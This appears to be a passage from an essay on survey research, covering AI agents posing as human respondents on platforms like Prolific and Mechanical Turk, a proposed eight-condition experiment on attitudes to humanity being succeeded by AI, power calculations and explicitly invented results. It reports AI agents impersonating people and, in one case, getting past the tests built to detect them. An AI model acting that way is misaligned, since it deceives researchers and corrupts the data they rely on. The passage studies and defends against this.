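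Researchers dispute how often this happens. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that monitors its members over time. One of them works for Prolific, and another used to advise it. Prolific also paid for a study that found likely AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and in about 16% of those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood replied that outsiders can't check Prolific's detection tool.

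In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested their tools on 211 people who answered in person, and only 2.4% failed. Online, the share who failed ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, though some of them were probably people who pasted in text or looked up answers rather than AI agents. Both research teams found that the problem was worst on Mechanical Turk. Caviola and colleagues used that platform for eight of their nine studies of population ethics, but they published those studies in 2022, before AI agents of this kind were available.

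AI-written answers could bias a succession poll in either direction. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, the responses that failed their tests averaged 2.47 and the rest averaged 1.04, which suggests that AI-written answers would inflate approval of AI. But Westwood's program refused to endorse some statements in a questionnaire about wanting chaos, probably because of its safety training, and the same training might make a language model reject the end of humanity whatever the details.

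Ordinary cheating by people may be a bigger problem for online surveys than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global trade in which people with little English take surveys for money and are mistaken for bots.

### An experiment with eight conditions

A better study would vary three features separately: whether the end is violent or painless, whether AI succeeds humanity or nothing does, and whether people choose the end or someone imposes it. Two versions of each feature make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions, and each respondent would read one of them at random. The painless, chosen end with an AI heir could read:

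> In 2200, every adult on Earth freely agrees that humanity should come to an end. From then on no more children are born, and everyone already alive lives out a long life in comfort. After the last person has died, animals and plants live on. AI systems carry on civilisation. They have feelings, lead happy lives and treat one another well.

The violent, imposed end without an heir could read:

> In 2200, a small group of people decides that humanity should come to an end, and nobody else has a say. Weapons then kill everyone on Earth, many of them slowly and in pain. After the last person has died, animals and plants live on. Nothing carries on civilisation.

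Swapping the sentences about the decision, the deaths and the heirs gives the other six versions. Humans make the decision in every version, so the heirs are never responsible for any deaths. If the heirs did the killing, respondents might reject them as murderers, and we would learn little about attitudes to being replaced.

The design still doesn't separate killing from pain in the violent versions, or the heirs' consciousness, happiness and kindness from one another. If the heirs affected the answers, a later study could vary their qualities one at a time. The violent, chosen end is also hard to believe, since few people can imagine eight billion others agreeing to a painful death. If respondents rejected it as implausible, the four painless conditions would still cover every combination of heirs and consent.

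After reading the text, respondents would answer these questions:

1. How do the people in the story die, who made the decision, and what carries on civilisation afterwards? (Three multiple-choice questions, as a comprehension check.)
2. How good or bad would this outcome be, from −3 (extremely bad) to +3 (extremely good)?
3. Would it be acceptable for this to happen? (Yes, no or not sure.)
4. Compare it with a future in which humans live on alongside happy AI systems that treat them well. Which would be better, or would they be equally good?
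5. When you answered, did you picture any AI systems as having feelings? (Yes, no, not sure or there were none.)

The rating has to come before the comparison, because the comparison mentions coexistence, which could make extinction look worse. The comparison should have the same wording in all eight conditions, and the researchers should randomise the order of the answer options. In Mercer's survey, options gained an average of 7 points when they came first.

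The comprehension check shows whether people read the text, and the last question shows whether those who read about conscious machines accepted that the machines were conscious. Cameron, DeShazo and Johnson (2011) used similar follow-up questions to measure how far respondents had departed from a scenario, and corrected for it statistically.

The main analysis should include everyone, even respondents who didn't picture machines with feelings. Dropping them would undo the random assignment, because the conditions with an heir would keep only people who find conscious machines easy to imagine, while the conditions without an heir would still contain everybody. Any difference between conditions might then come from the people instead of the story. Results for respondents who did picture machines with feelings should be reported separately.

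Trap questions and tests for AI should come before the story, so that the version someone reads can't affect whether they fail. Zhang and colleagues advise combining several tests, such as checks on typing patterns and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. An agent whose designer knew the tests got past them, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned.

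Any careless respondents who got through would distort the percentages more than the comparisons. If they ignore the story, they raise the acceptance rate by about the same amount in every condition. In the earlier example, a tenth of the sample is careless and 60% of them say yes. If sincere acceptance rises from 20% to 30% between two conditions, the recorded figures are 24% and 33%. Both are too high, but the difference between them is 9 points, close to the sincere difference of 10.

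### How many people to ask

The number of respondents depends on how small a difference the researchers want to find. Suppose they want to be able to detect a rise in acceptance from 20% in one condition to 30% in another. They use the usual 5% threshold for significance and want 80% power, meaning that if the rise is real, they have an 80% chance of finding it. The number needed in each condition is

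n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 293.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 0.25 is the average of the two acceptance rates, and the 0.1 is the difference between them. Because that difference is squared, detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

With 293 people in each of eight conditions, the study would need 2,344 people. If 18% failed the trap questions, as in Mercer's survey, the researchers would have to recruit about 2,860 to end up with that many. At the 23 cents per answer that the blogger paid, the seven questions (counting the comprehension check as three) would cost about $3,800 for 2,344 people, though a platform with better checks might well charge more.

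An opt-in sample would be adequate for comparing the conditions, but not for estimating how many people in the country accept succession. Pew draws its random samples from a list of American home addresses, so people can't sign themselves up and large-scale fraud is impractical.

### Reading the results

These results are invented. They show the percentage who call each ending acceptable, with 293 people in each condition.

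| Ending (invented data) | No heir | AI heir |
|---|---|---|
| Violent, imposed | 4% | 4% |
| Violent, chosen | 8% | 12% |
| Painless, imposed | 12% | 16% |
| Painless, chosen | 28% | 48% |

The main effect of a feature is the average difference it makes across all versions of the other features. Acceptance averages 20% in the four conditions with an heir and 13% in the four without, so the main effect of an heir is 7 points. The main effect is 15 points for choice (24% compared with 9%) and 19 points for a painless end (26% compared with 7%).

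The 7-point average describes hardly anyone's reaction. An heir adds 20 points when the end is painless and chosen, but nothing when it is violent and imposed. This is an interaction, meaning the effect of one feature depends on another. To measure the interaction between heir and choice, the researchers would average over violent and painless endings. An heir then adds 12 points if people chose the end (the average of 4 and 20) and 2 points if someone imposed it (the average of 0 and 4), so the interaction is 10 points. With these numbers, the margin of error would put the interaction between about 4 and 16 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

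If real data looked like this, a worthy heir would matter to many people, but mainly when humanity had agreed to die out. A headline that an AI heir makes extinction 7 points more acceptable would be correct but would omit the main finding, which is how much the effect depends on that agreement.

Interactions are harder to detect than main effects because they compare one difference with another, which in a design like this doubles the margin of error. With 2,344 people and acceptance rates around 20% to 25%, the study could reliably detect a main effect of about 5 points, but an interaction would have to be about 10 points. Finding no significant interaction therefore wouldn't show that consent makes no difference to how people see an heir.

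Asking people to compare succession with coexistence could change the result again. Suppose that, of the 293 people who read about humanity choosing a painless end and leaving an heir, 141 (48%) call this acceptable, but only 15 (5%) prefer it to living alongside the machines.
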